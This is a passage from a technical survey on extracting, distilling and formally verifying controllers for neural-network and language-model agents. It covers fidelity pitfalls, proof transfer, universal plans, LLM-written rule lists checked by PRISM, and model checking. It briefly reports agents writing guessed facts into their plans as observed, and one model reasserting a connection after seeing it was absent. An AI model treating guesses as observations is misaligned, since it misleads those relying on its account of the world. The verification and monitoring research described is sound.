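A tree that takes only the current input can copy only a memoryless policy. A recurrent neural network has a memory, a list of real numbers that it updates after each observation. Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, turn such a network into a finite-state controller. They train a second, smaller network to compress the memory into a short code whose entries are −1, 0 or 1, and to reconstruct the memory from the code. They do the same for the observations. Then they insert both compressors into the original network,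 so that every observation and every memory update passes through a code, and if necessary retrain the combined network to match the original's action probabilities. Finally, they run the combined network, list the codes that occur and the transitions between them, and merge codes that lead to identical behavior.

In artificial tasks where Koul and colleagues knew the smallest correct machine, the method found it in 11 of 12 settings. For Pong, it reduced about 380 memory codes to three or four states. The next state depended only on the latest observation, so the network was following a memoryless policy even though it had memory. The Bowling network ignored the screen and played a fixed sequence of actions that ended in a loop, which is hard to notice by watching the network play.

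The copy for Breakout had a best score of 423, against 773 for its network. After clearing the first board, the player has to press the fire button to continue, and the copy never pressed it. This situation is so rare in the records that the compressors had not learned to reproduce the button press. The error would barely lower a fidelity score, since it is only one button press in a long game.

*Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (2020) adapted the compression method to POMDPs. In *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) train a recurrent network on simulations of a known POMDP that is too large for ordinary solvers. They then treat the network as a black box and learn a finite-state controller from its recorded runs. Software can calculate the controller's expected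 reward, but they could only estimate the network's expected reward by simulation, because the network's memory can take infinitely many values. On problems with large state spaces, their method outperformed the leading solvers.

For language-model agents, the records are usually transcripts. Lopez-Miguel and Bartocci (2026), in *ATLAS*, use a language model to group the steps in a transcript into more abstract events, then fit a finite-state machine to the sequences of events. They tried this on an agent that tests computers for security flaws, and the machines showed its decision points, its successful routes and the loops it got stuck in. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) uses compact machines of this kind for monitoring. A machine built from transcripts contains only the branches the agent took, so it doesn't show what the agent would do in other situations.

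### Agreement and performance

How often a copy agrees with its network does not reliably predict how well it performs. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) reports that one simple copy chose the same action as its network 82.9% of the time in Ms. Pac-Man but played poorly. In Road Runner, a decision tree agreed with its network only 54.7% of the time and got a higher score.

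Fidelity can also be high for trivial reasons. *ReShap* (2026) compares copies of several networks on the same two games, and one type of network took the same action throughout its recorded runs. A copy that always took that action would have had perfect fidelity on those records. When actions are continuous, such as the force on a cart, exact agreement is too strict a test, so *ORCAID* (2026) reports the average squared error and the ratio of the copy's reward to the network's.

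The result also depends on whether the test states come from the network's runs or the copy's. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a tree that copies a network for balancing a pole on a cart. On recorded states, the tree's forces closely tracked the network's. When the tree controlled the cart, it switched rapidly between pushing left and right, whereas the network pushed smoothly. The test should use states reached by whichever controller will run the system.

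### What a proof about the copy establishes

Proving properties of trees is faster than proving them of neural networks. Bastani and colleagues took less than three seconds per state to calculate how much the input to their Pong tree could change before its action changed. They tested a verification tool for neural networks on the same five states, using a network trained for the purpose. It took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of them and ran out of time after an hour on the fifth.

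Bastani and colleagues also examined a simplified Pong in which the ball bounces off three walls and a paddle. A tree with 31 nodes played perfectly in tests, but when they tried to prove that it never loses, they found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle oscillates and may miss the ball. The original network did not make this mistake. They added a node to the tree and proved that the repaired tree never loses. The proof doesn't cover the network, and they note that they cannot tell whether it loses from some other position.

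In general, a property of the copy carries over to the network only on runs where the two agree at every step. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest probability that they choose differently at any step, given that they have agreed so far. For any event $E$ within $T$ steps,

$$|P_{\text{network}}(E) - P_{\text{copy}}(E)| \;\le\; 1 - (1 - \varepsilon)^T \;\le\; T\varepsilon.$$

The middle expression is the chance of at least one disagreement if each step carries the full risk $\varepsilon$, and it grows quickly:

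| Agreement per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 99.9% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 99.99% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

Suppose a network handles refunds, and the policy "check until answered, then pay" copies it with 99.9% fidelity. In 10,000 cases the network makes about 21,000 decisions, of which about 21 differ from the copy's. The copy provably never pays from U, but the network could be paying from U in all 21. They could also be harmless escalations, and the fidelity score would be the same.

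Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, try to extend a proof about decision trees to the networks they were distilled from. The networks control teams of five to seven simulated drones that exchange messages. Each drone's tree has about 1,800 internal nodes at one of the depths they used, and average fidelity is 97.9%. Using PRISM, which computes the probabilities of events in a formal model, they calculate a 0.3% chance of a collision, below their limit of 1%.

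If disagreements were independent, a tree with 97.9% fidelity would agree with its drone's network throughout a 200-step run only 1.4% of the time, so the inequality gives no useful guarantee. Five drones make 1,000 decisions in such a run. Even if the 0.3% were exact for the trees, the inequality would guarantee a figure below 1% for the networks only if the trees and networks disagreed on fewer than seven decisions in a million. The test set's 20,000 examples are far too few to establish such a low rate.

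Farooq and Iqbal allow for some disagreement between a tree and its network by having the model replace the tree's action with a random one at a rate estimated from test data. They don't claim that this rate is a safe overestimate, and a network's departures from its tree may be concentrated in dangerous situations. They therefore simulated the original networks, and the results differed from the model's by less than 0.6 percentage points. This is good evidence that agents controlled by the networks rarely collide, but it comes from testing the networks, and the proof about the trees adds little to it.

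Developers can avoid the problem by deploying the copy, so that the proof applies to the controller in use. Hudák and colleagues do this, using their network only to find a good finite-state controller. However, the copy may perform worse than the original network. The performance loss was about 4% for the running robot and 45% for Breakout.

An engineer can instead prove that the copy and the network agree. This is easy when there are few possible inputs. If a deterministic refund network can receive only two inputs, one for U and one for C, the engineer can try both and write down an exact table. When the inputs are continuous, the engineer has to prove that the network chooses each leaf's action for every input that reaches that leaf. Researchers turned to copies because such proofs about networks are slow.

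### From policies to intentions and back

A tree or state machine lists actions but not the aims behind them. Agents built on the belief-desire-intention (BDI) architecture have explicit aims. They have beliefs about the world, desires for certain states, and intentions, which are states they have committed to bringing about. *On the relationship between MDPs and the BDI architecture* (Simari and Parsons, 2006) translates between MDP policies and i-plans, which are sequences of actions for reaching an intended state.

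The procedure for turning a policy into an i-plan follows the policy from the current state, assumes that every action has its most likely outcome, and stops at a state that is better than its neighbors, which becomes the intention. For the refund policy "check until answered, then pay", the result is "check, pay", with R as the intention. The translation loses the instructions for less likely outcomes. An agent that carried out this i-plan blindly would pay even when a customer didn't answer. A BDI agent is supposed to notice the unexpected outcome and make a new plan, but the i-plan doesn't determine the new plan. Without the assumption about likely outcomes, the procedure would produce a tree.

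In the other direction, Simari and Parsons give each state-action pair in the i-plan a value equal to its step number times the plan's usefulness, and give all other pairs 0. The policy chooses the action with the highest value in each state. Value iteration, a standard algorithm for solving MDPs, then spreads these values to states that the plan doesn't visit. If value iteration stops early, an agent that has strayed from the plan's path will take the shortest way back to it, even if there is a better route to the goal.

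This translation loses the order of steps when a plan visits the same state more than once. For example, the i-plan for a customer who never answers is "check, check, check, escalate". Checking in U ends up with the value 3 and escalating in U with the value 4, so the resulting policy escalates immediately. Splitting U by the number of unanswered checks fixes this, as it did for the three-check plan.

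The policy also reflects only the intentions the agent had at the time of translation, so it may be wrong once the agent adopts others. Simari and Parsons point out that one could run the agent's planner in every state and record the action it chooses, but this would take at least as much computation as solving the MDP directly. They also prove that the i-plans follow the optimal policy if the agent always picks the intention and the plan with the highest expected utility and breaks ties the same way. BDI agents usually choose an intention before working out how much effort it would take to achieve, so they rarely meet this condition.

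### A world model from an agent's choices

Planning produces a policy from a model of the environment and a goal. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) does the reverse, producing a model of the environment from an agent's policy for many goals. It assumes that the environment has finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. The refund table satisfies these assumptions if a new case in U follows each finished one.

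The agent sees the full state, acts deterministically and receives a goal as part of its input. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, each of which must hold now, at the next step or eventually, or a choice between several such sequences. The depth of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. The agent must be competent, in the sense that for every goal $\psi$ up to a certain depth,

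$$P(\psi \mid \pi) \ge (1 - \delta) \max_{\pi'} P(\psi \mid \pi').$$

With $\delta = 0.2$, for example, the agent succeeds at least 80% as often as the best possible agent.

The procedure offers the agent a choice between two bets. Suppose an analyst wants to know $p$, the probability that a customer answers a check. The analyst gives the agent a goal that it can meet in either of two ways. It can start by checking and then get at most $k$ answers from ten later checks in U, or it can start by escalating and then get more than $k$ answers from those ten checks. The agent's first action shows which bet it chose. The analyst repeats this with $k = 0, 1, 2$ and so on. At $k = 8$ an optimal agent still bets on more than $k$ answers, because the probability of that is 0.74. At $k = 9$ it switches, because the probability of at most nine answers is 0.65. Dividing the switching point $k^* = 9$ by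 the ten checks gives the estimate $\hat p = 0.9$.

The match with the true value is partly luck, since an optimal agent would also switch at 9 if $p$ were 0.93. With $n$ tries, the error satisfies

$$|\hat p - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{p(1 - p)}{n(1 - \delta)}}.$$

This follows because the switching point must lie near the median number of answers. The bound is 0.095 for ten tries and an optimal agent, and 0.011 for 1,000 tries and $\delta = 0.2$. A goal with $n$ tries has depth $2n + 1$, so the estimate is accurate only if the agent is competent at long sequences of sub-goals. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and next state gives the whole transition function.

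The estimate can miss rare events. A payment from U goes to the wrong account with probability 0.05. In ten payments, the chance that none goes wrong is 60%, so an optimal agent bets on "at most zero" straight away and the estimate is 0. The analyst needs at least 14 payments to detect the risk. Richens and colleagues also prove that the choices of an agent that cares only about the next step need not reveal anything about the transition probabilities.

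One experiment tested a simplified procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. With goals of up to 50 repetitions, the average error fell from 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps of experience to 0.034 for agents trained on 10,000. Every agent failed some goals completely, so the procedure can work even when the competence assumption is false. But these agents planned with an explicit learned model, which the procedure had no access to, so the experiment doesn't show how well the procedure works on a network trained without such a model.

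*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomize their actions. The proof now requires $\delta < 1/2$, because an agent that chooses between the two bets by coin toss always achieves at least half of the best possible success rate while revealing nothing. The error still shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, though the bound is looser.

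The extended theorem holds even if the agent can't see the state, which is surprising because this includes environments where all states look the same. It holds because the goals refer to the true states and have no time limit. An agent that moves at random will eventually make all the required tries without noticing, so the only decision that matters is which bet to take at the start. Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if slow success counted for less, and that an agent whose goals concern only its observations doesn't need to know the underlying environment.

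Cifuentes also simplifies the bets for deterministic agents. The original goals combine a huge number of sequences, one for each order in which the answers could arrive. The new goals combine only two, such as "$r$ answers in a row" and "one silence". In the refund example, an optimal agent prefers 21 answers in a row to one silence ($0.9^{21} \approx 0.109$ against 0.1), but not 22 ($0.9^{22} \approx 0.098$). These two choices place $p$ between 0.897 and 0.901. In general, the error shrinks in proportion to $(\log n)/n$.

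An ordinary refund agent doesn't satisfy the theorem's assumptions because it has only one goal. The policy "check until answered, then pay" would be the same if customers answered only half the time, so it reveals very little about $p$.

When the theorem applies, it recovers the environment's transition table, not a short description of the controller. A small tree and a large network that are equally competent would yield roughly the same table. Richens and colleagues add that the theorem doesn't establish whether the agent uses the model to plan. An analyst also can't work out the controller from the table and the goal, because several policies may be equally good. For example, if the goal is to end in R or E, checking until answered and escalating at once both succeed with probability 1, and only the agent's behavior shows which it follows.

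## Can a language model write a controller as an explicit plan?

An engineer can ask a language model to write a controller as a list of rules or a program, rather than extract one from a network whose policy nobody wrote down. The engineer then runs that text in place of the model, so a proof about the text applies to the controller in use. The main objection, which predates language models by decades, is that a complete map from situations to actions may be too large to write.

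### The dispute over universal plans

Schoppers (1987), in *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments*, proposed giving a planner a goal but no starting state. The planner then can't plan for a single course of events, so it has to specify a reaction to every anticipated situation. Schoppers called the result a universal plan. Which part the robot executes depends on what happens, so one universal plan replaces all the ordinary plans that lead to the goal. Schoppers (1989), in *Representation and automatic synthesis of reaction plans*, compared such plans to production systems, which are programs made of condition-action rules.

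Ginsberg objected in *Universal Planning* (1989) that most maps from situations to actions have no short description. With 20 yes-or-no features, there are $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ combinations of features. If a policy can assign any of four actions to each combination, there are $4^{1{,}048{,}576}$ policies. Singling out one of them takes two bits per combination, or 2,097,152 bits. A computer can store that easily, but nobody could read a table with a million entries. With 60 features, the table would need about $2.3 \times 10^{18}$ bits.

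A cleverer encoding doesn't help with most policies. Ginsberg considers circuits with $g$ logic gates, $n$ binary sensors and $a$ output wires. Each gate has two inputs and is one of 16 types, and each of the $2g + a$ connections can come from any gate or sensor. The number of different circuits is therefore at most

$$16^g (g + n)^{2g + a}.$$

With 20 sensors and four actions, which two output wires can encode, this number doesn't reach $4^{1{,}048{,}576}$, the number of possible policies, until $g$ is about 58,800. So nearly all the policies need more than 58,000 gates, and each additional sensor almost doubles the number of gates needed.

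Ginsberg's example is a robot that has to stack nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake", a task with more than $9! = 362{,}880$ possible situations. He also doubted that a few sensor readings could determine what to do. For example, if a baby keeps moving the blocks, a person might carry two blocks at once or lock the baby in the bathroom, and the choice may depend on whose baby it is. But he did not object to planning in advance for every reasonably likely contingency, provided the agent can plan again when something else happens. Nils Nilsson had suggested allowing for this by making "plan" one of the actions in the table.

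In *Penguins Can Make Cake*, Chapman (1989) replied that the counting argument is about arbitrary functions. The same argument would prove that vision is impossible, because an arbitrary function of an image's pixels is just as large. Real tasks have structure, and a controller with memory can exploit more of it. To make the point, Chapman spent a day writing Blockhead, a program that copies any stack of lettered blocks. He demonstrated it on 45 blocks, which have about $10^{56}$ arrangements, and its circuit used only 152 gates.

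Blockhead moves a few markers over the scene. One marker climbs the stack to be copied, a second finds a block with the matching letter, and a third finds the top of any pile on that block. Blockhead moves the pile to the table one block at a time, adds the matching block to the copy, and goes on to the next letter. It keeps no record of where the other blocks are, so the number of arrangements doesn't matter.

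However, the 152 gates don't include Blockhead's visual system, which can find a block with a given letter in a single operation. Ginsberg had already complained that Nilsson's solution to the fruitcake problem relied on special sensors that indicated how much of the word was finished and which block to move first. Chapman's visual operations are far more general, but both controllers are small partly because another component computes their inputs.

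*In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches* (Schoppers, 1989) defended universal plans as a way of trading memory for speed, since an agent that has stored its reactions can respond sooner. *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers* (Ginsberg, 1989) then distinguished plans that give an action for every situation from plans that store the results of earlier planning for some situations.

The counting argument doesn't settle whether the policies people want are among the compact ones. Jonsson and Backstrom, in *On the Size of Reactive Plans*, proved under a standard complexity assumption that in general they are not. Their proof uses planning problems whose starting state encodes a logical formula, and whose goal is reachable exactly when some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies the formula. A universal plan that reached the goal whenever possible could therefore be used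 to test whether a formula is satisfiable. If such a plan were always small and fast to run, the polynomial hierarchy, a ladder of complexity classes, would collapse, which most complexity theorists think doesn't happen.

Dropping either requirement makes the problem easy. A huge decision tree can give the next action quickly, and a small planner can recompute the shortest plan at every step if it has enough time.

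These results rule out a general method, but particular families of problems can still have short policies, like the cleaning robot's policy that works for a row of any length. Researchers call the search for such policies generalized planning. Aichmüller, Ståhlberg and colleagues (2026) observe in *Efficient Lookahead Encoding and Abstracted Width for Learning General Policies* that symbolic methods give transparent policies but often scale poorly, while neural networks scale better but are opaque. Their networks outperform LAMA, a strong classical planner, on a benchmark that includes a problem with 488 blocks. A language model could instead write policies as readable rules, though the rules would also need to be correct.

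### Rules over named features

Arya, Mora and colleagues (2026), in *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems*, had language models write controllers for whole families of environments. Their main test is a robot that must visit three goals in order on a grid while an obstacle patrols part of the map. Each move works as intended 70% of the time, and otherwise the robot slips to one side or the other with equal probability. The robot must reach each goal with probability at least 0.8, reach the goals in the right order with probability at least 0.8, and avoid the obstacle on the way to each goal with probability at least 0.7.

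A controller is an ordered list of rules, each with a condition and an action. The conditions use named features of the possible moves. For example, "closer" means that a move shortens the path to the next goal, and "risky" means that it could slip onto the obstacle's patrol route or into a later goal. A rule whose action is "any" allows every move that meets its condition. In each state, the robot follows the first rule that allows at least one move. If no rule does, it may make any move. Because a rule list can allow several moves in the same state, it is a permissive strategy. Before deployment, the system freezes the list by fixing an order of preference among the allowed moves.

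In the same format, the three-check refund plan takes three lines:

```
1. answered         → pay
2. checks < limit   → check
3. true             → escalate
```

The list also works for a shop that allows five checks, because "limit" is a named constant. Arya and colleagues enforce this kind of generality by rejecting any list that contains a number other than 0 or 1.

The language model writes a list of rules for a few small training maps. PRISM, the model checker that Farooq and Iqbal used for drones, then computes how likely the list is to meet each requirement in the worst case. If the list fails, the language model receives feedback about the states where runs most often go wrong. The feedback includes the rule that chose the move in each state and the features and immediate risk of every move, but not which move is best. In one early draft, the worst-case probability of avoiding the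 obstacle before the first goal was only 0.187. The feedback included a state where a rule allowed only a downward move, which had a 15% chance of a collision. The language model added "not risky" to the rule, which excluded risky moves wherever the rule applied.

The system runs this exchange six or eight times from scratch, for up to seven rounds each time. A conventional search program then repairs the best lists with small edits, such as dropping a rule, adding a condition or swapping two neighboring rules, as long as each edit improves the results.

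Arya and colleagues tested the finished lists on maps the language model had not seen, most larger than the training maps. A list passes on a map only if PRISM verifies every requirement. They compared the lists with decision trees trained on optimal policies for the training maps, and with policies from reinforcement learning.

| Controller | Random maps | Maps with a common layout |
|---|---|---|
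| Rule lists by Claude Haiku 5.5 | 91.3% | 89.4% |
| Rule lists by Gemini 3.8 Flash | 85.1% | 94.4% |
| Rule lists by GPT-6 Luna | 84.9% | 68.1% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 without repair | 85.7% | 71.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 with restarts in place of feedback | 77.0% | 75.0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, first draft only | 76.2% | 43.1% |
| Reinforcement learning with the same features | 77.0% | 60.2% |
| Decision trees with the same features | 57.7% | 59.7% |
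| Decision trees with raw variables | 1.2% | 0% |

The full loop with Claude Haiku 5.5 passed on about 90% of new maps, compared with at most 77% for the decision trees and the policies from reinforcement learning. The lists were also much shorter, averaging 17 to 46 rules depending on the benchmark, while the trees had 256 to 36,031 nodes.

The checker contributed much of this success. First drafts passed on half or fewer of the maps they were written for. With the same limit on attempts, feedback on failures raised coverage of random maps by 14 points more than starting over did. Earlier studies of deterministic tasks had found that asking again worked about as well as reporting the errors. Repair helped most on maps with a common layout, where a draft often fell just short of one requirement. Of the other two models, repair helped only GPT-6 Luna on new maps, and only on those with a common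 layout.

The features contributed even more. On random maps, named features raised the decision trees from 1.2% to 57.7%, closing more than half the gap to the rule lists. Evaluating the feature "closer" requires finding a shortest path, so it does some of the planning before the rules apply, much as Nilsson's sensors did. Arya and colleagues wrote the features by hand for each domain. They didn't test the language models with other features, and they leave it to future work to have the models write their own.

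People also supplied the environment model, including the slip probabilities and the obstacle's route. As with the Belief-State Engine, the guarantee holds only if that model is exact.

In a second task, the controller schedules requests to a Mars rover's resource manager to try to make the manager grant two conflicting requests at once. Rule lists from all three language models passed on every new instance. Trees on raw variables did equally well because the best actions hardly change between instances.

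In the long games of Pac-Man, no controller kept the probability of being caught at or below the required 0.56. The rule lists got closest. They came from games of 14 to 18 moves and still met the requirement at 20 moves, but they failed in every longer game that Arya and colleagues tried, including the final tests at 50 and 100 moves. This was a severe test, since even the best possible policy for 50 moves would be caught with a probability only 0.009 below the limit.

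### Reusing a written controller

Generating a list took a median of 808 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds to verify a stored list on a new instance. Computing a policy for a single map directly from its model took 15 to 103 times as long as verifying a list, but less time than generating one. A new list therefore saves time only if the system reuses it. For maps with a common layout, the time saved made up for the time spent generating the list after about nine maps of 10 × 10 cells or three of 14 × 14.

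Arya and colleagues therefore built a manager that reuses lists when possible. Before each run, it checks whether the current list passes on the new map. If not, it tries the other lists in its library, and if none passes, it prompts the language model for a new one. If generation fails too, the manager postpones the run or uses a policy computed for that map alone, if PRISM can export one. In one case, the current list had a 0.793 probability of reaching the second goal before the third, just under the required 0.8. The new list's probability was 0.822, so the manager deployed it and added it to the library.

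This is close to Ginsberg's idea of storing earlier plans and planning again when none fits, except that a model checker decides whether a stored plan fits. Across three sequences totalling 36 runs, stored lists alone were enough for 30 or 31 runs, depending on the initial library. Generating new lists raised this to 34 or 35. The new lists were seldom essential later, because an original list usually passed on the same maps.

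### Straight-line plans and hidden facts

The grid robot knows its own position, the obstacle's position and the map. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability*, studied language-model agents that lack some of the facts they need. In one of their two tasks, the agent has to fetch a coin from a known room in a nine-room building but doesn't know how the rooms connect. The agents write plans without branches and make a new plan when the old one ends or fails.

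The agents differ in how they produce a plan and how they handle missing facts. A planner writes the actions itself, whereas a formalizer describes the problem in PDDL, a standard planning language, and leaves the planning to a conventional solver. An aggressive agent guesses the missing facts and plans all the way to the goal. A conservative agent uses only what it has been told or has observed, so it usually plans as far as an unexplored room and then extends the plan.

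Some of the aggressive agents, but none of the conservative ones, also received statistics about the buildings, for example that room 2 is directly east of room 1 in 86% of them. Huang and colleagues ran 100 coin problems with each of three models (DeepSeek-Flash, Gemini-3-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B), and the table averages the results over the models. A failed attempt is a round of planning that doesn't reach the goal, usually because the environment rejects an action.

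| Method | Problems solved | Failed attempts | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative planner | 100% | 0.04 | 4.4 |
| Aggressive planner | 99% | 2.8 | 3.8 |
| Aggressive planner with statistics | 100% | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Conservative formalizer | 92% | 0.7 | 5.1 |
| Aggressive formalizer | 91% | 3.0 | 4.2 |
| Aggressive formalizer with statistics | 90% | 2.1 | 3.3 |

Without statistics, guessing saves less than one call per problem and causes between two and three extra failures. With statistics, it saves roughly 40% of the calls, though guessing agents still fail more often than conservative ones. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of guessing, because a conservative agent might also have saved calls if it could have used the statistics to choose which room to explore first.

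When the conservative formalizer with DeepSeek-Flash failed, it was nearly always because the model had not updated the agent's location in its problem description, rather than because of a wrong guess. Formalizers did much worse on a second task, which involved moving household objects, and those using Qwen3.8-27B solved at most 30% of the problems.

Huang and colleagues also tried a planner that starts with guesses and becomes conservative after several failures. With statistics, it averaged about 1.05 failed attempts and 2.9 calls, so it made fewer errors but was slightly less efficient.

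The aggressive formalizers often used the statistics to write likely connections into the problem description as if they had observed them, and did so more often when the stated percentage was higher. Gemini-3-Flash sometimes reasserted a likely connection after seeing that it was absent. The format is partly responsible, because a standard PDDL problem file can only list a connection or omit it, and can't record that it has an 86% chance of existing. A route that depends on four independent connections, each with that probability, exists only 55% of the time. All the statistics in the experiment were accurate, so it doesn't show how much harm inaccurate ones would do.

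In these tasks, a rejected action leaves the world unchanged and prompts a new plan. The refund agent lacks this protection. An aggressive version would plan "check, pay", guessing that the customer will answer. If the customer doesn't, the payment still goes through, and no rejected action prompts a new plan. A conservative agent would plan only the check and call the model again after seeing the result. Huang and colleagues recommend conservative planning when failures are serious or irreversible.

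### What a branching plan would change

A contingent plan for the same case is "check; if the customer answers, pay; otherwise check again". It avoids the guess without calling the model after every reply, because the model has already written what to do in both cases. For the coin task, a branching plan could try the 86% connection first and include a second route in case that connection is missing. An analyst could also inspect or verify both branches before the agent moves, whereas a replanning agent doesn't produce the second route until it needs one.

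Replanning can also go wrong when every plan is correct. Jonsson and Backstrom describe an agent that could reach its goal in one step, but whose planner always adds an unnecessary first step of flipping a switch. Each plan works if the agent carries it out in full, but an agent that makes a new plan after every step flips the switch forever. Checking whether a written policy is a strong cyclic plan would find this loop.

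Huang and colleagues point out that contingent planners and POMDP solvers can plan under uncertainty, but need complete models that people specify by hand. The full tree of a contingent plan can also be very large, because it needs a branch for every combination of exits that the agent might see. In the coin task, each room can have exits in up to four directions, which gives 16 combinations.

A program with a loop avoids this growth. Huang and colleagues tested one such program, which uses no language model, as a comparison method. It keeps a map of what it has seen and repeatedly goes to the nearest unvisited room. It solved all 100 coin problems in an average of 7.15 actions, against 4.09 for a planner that could see the whole building. A language model could write such a program once and would not be needed to run it.

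### Programs for recurring computer tasks

*Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (Suh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to office and scientific software. An ordinary computer-use agent looks at the screen and chooses every click anew, even if it has done the same job many times. The paper's method turns the job into a contingent plan, written as a program whose loops, variables and branches are ordinary code. The program calls a neural model only for sensing, either to find things on the screen, such as the "File" menu, or to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a document is open.

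The method starts with a record of an agent's attempt at a task, whether or not it succeeded. A language model converts the record into a program and replaces screen coordinates with descriptions like "the File menu". The system runs the program, and two automated judges check for errors, one by inspecting the final state of the computer and the other by comparing successive screens. If they find a problem, an agent continues the task from that point, and a coding model uses the agent's actions to revise the program. The cycle repeats until the program passes or the budget runs out.

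Suh and colleagues ran each finished program three times on 169 tasks from ScienceBoard and 361 from OSWorld, and compared it with an agent using the same model. "One run" in the table is the average success rate, and "all three" is the share of tasks that succeeded every time.

| Benchmark and model | Agent, one run | Agent, all three | Program, one run | Program, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
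| ScienceBoard, GPT-5.6 Terra | 27.0% | 13.6% | 29.2% | 26.0% |
| ScienceBoard, Claude Opus 5 | 38.7% | 29.6% | 48.7% | 42.6% |
| OSWorld, GPT-5.6 Terra | 55.9% | 34.6% | 53.6% | 50.4% |
| OSWorld, Claude Opus 5 | 74.1% | 68.4% | 72.9% | 72.0% |

On OSWorld, the programs succeeded slightly less often than the agents on a single run but were more reliable over three runs. They were also 15 to 217 times cheaper per run, and the savings covered the cost of writing them after 3 to 27 runs. Programs converted directly from agents' records, without revision, were about as repeatable but less often correct. The consistency therefore came from writing the procedure as code, and testing and revision made the programs correct more often.

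The programs can also handle variations of a task. Suh and colleagues developed some of them on altered versions of tasks, with different file names, dates or starting screens, then tested them on the originals. The programs succeeded in all three runs on 55% of tasks with changed inputs and 60% of those with changed starting screens. Programs written by AutoRPA, an earlier method, succeeded on 37.5% and 51.4%. Programs that read the changing values from the request transferred much more often than those that kept values from training.

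Long tasks were harder. On OSWorld-V2, where a typical task takes a skilled person more than an hour, the programs fully succeeded in all three runs on 16.8% of tasks, compared with 22.4% for the agent. The programs averaged 970 lines, and many of their mistakes came from having to recompute values that the agent had read from the screen.

Unlike the rule lists, these programs come with no proof, because nobody has a model that gives the probability of each next screen. The evidence for them comes from test runs and fallible judges. Depending on the benchmark and model, the judges rejected 69% to 94% of unreliable programs but accepted only 11% to 40% of reliable ones. The programs also branch on a neural model's answers, so a wrong answer about the screen can make a correct program take the wrong branch.

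Suh and colleagues therefore tested a further check, in which a model examines the screen before each action that changes something. They started correct programs from unexpected screens, which produced 24 actions that the check should have stopped. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B failed to stop 17 of them, and Qwen3.8-27B failed to stop 6. However, Qwen3.8-27B also wrongly interrupted between 9% and 25% of correct runs, compared with at most 8.4% for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

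## How is a controller checked against a model of its environment?

Suh and colleagues could only test their programs, because they had no model of the environment. With a model, software can calculate how a controller will perform in that environment. A model checker visits every state the controller can reach if there are only a few thousand. If there are far more, or the states vary continuously, the analyst needs methods that treat whole regions of states at once.

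### Building the induced Markov chain

The basic algorithm builds the part of the induced Markov chain that the controller can reach:

1. Put the initial state on a list.
2. Take a state off the list and query the controller for its action there.
3. Look up the possible next states in $T$ and add them to the chain with their probabilities.
4. Put any next state that is new on the list, and return to step 2 until the list is empty.

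In *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, a tutorial on the open-source model checker Storm, Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026) give two conditions for this to work. The software must recognize when two states are the same, so it has to compare everything that affects what happens next. The number of states must also be finite. With an unlimited counter, the exploration would never end, so their software stops exploring at a maximum size. Their example is a children's board game in which players pick fruit before a raven arrives. A version with two kinds of fruit and two pieces of each has 90 states, and the full game has about 22,500.

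The next step is to solve for the probability of a good or bad outcome. Let $x_s$ be the probability of ever reaching a target state from $s$. Then $x_s = 1$ if $s$ is a target, $x_s = 0$ if no path leads from $s$ to a target, and otherwise

$$x_s = \sum_{s'} P(s, s')\, x_{s'}.$$

The checker has to find the states with probability 0 before solving the equations, because a state that only loops back to itself would otherwise give the equation $x = x$, which any number solves.

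Suppose the refund policy is "check until answered, then pay" and the target is W (the wrong account). The checker queries the policy in U, gets "check", and adds C and U. It queries the policy in C, gets "pay", and adds R. The list is now empty. W never appeared, so the probability of reaching it is 0, and the checker has no equations to solve.

For a harder case, take the language-model agent whose parser retried unreadable outputs. In U it checks with probability 0.945, pays with probability 0.0525 and escalates with probability 0.0025. Suppose it always pays in C. The chain then has these moves from U:

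| Next state | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| C | 0.945 × 0.9 | 0.8505 |
| U | 0.945 × 0.1 | 0.0945 |
| R | 0.0525 × 0.95 | 0.049875 |
| W | 0.0525 × 0.05 | 0.002625 |
| E | | 0.0025 |

Only U needs an equation, $x_U = 0.002625 + 0.0945\,x_U$, which gives $x_U \approx 0.0029$. The agent pays the wrong account in about one case in 345.

The check doesn't depend on how the controller computes its actions, so the same algorithm works for a table, a neural network or a language model. For a controller with memory, each state of the chain is again a pair of a state and a memory value. If the controller chooses actions at random, the checker needs the probability of every action, not just one sampled action. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) checks trained policies of this kind.

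A language model assigns probabilities to tokens, and an action may be several tokens long. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, model the generated text as a Markov chain. At each step they keep the most likely tokens until these cover a chosen share of the probability, such as 90%, or reach a maximum number. All other tokens lead to a terminal state. Google's Gemma model needed three tokens per step on average to reach 90%. The method would suit a refund agent that replies with one word. Over ten tokens, though, the kept outputs may cover only $0.9^{10} \approx 35\%$ of the probability, and the remaining outputs are not checked.

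### Properties in temporal logic

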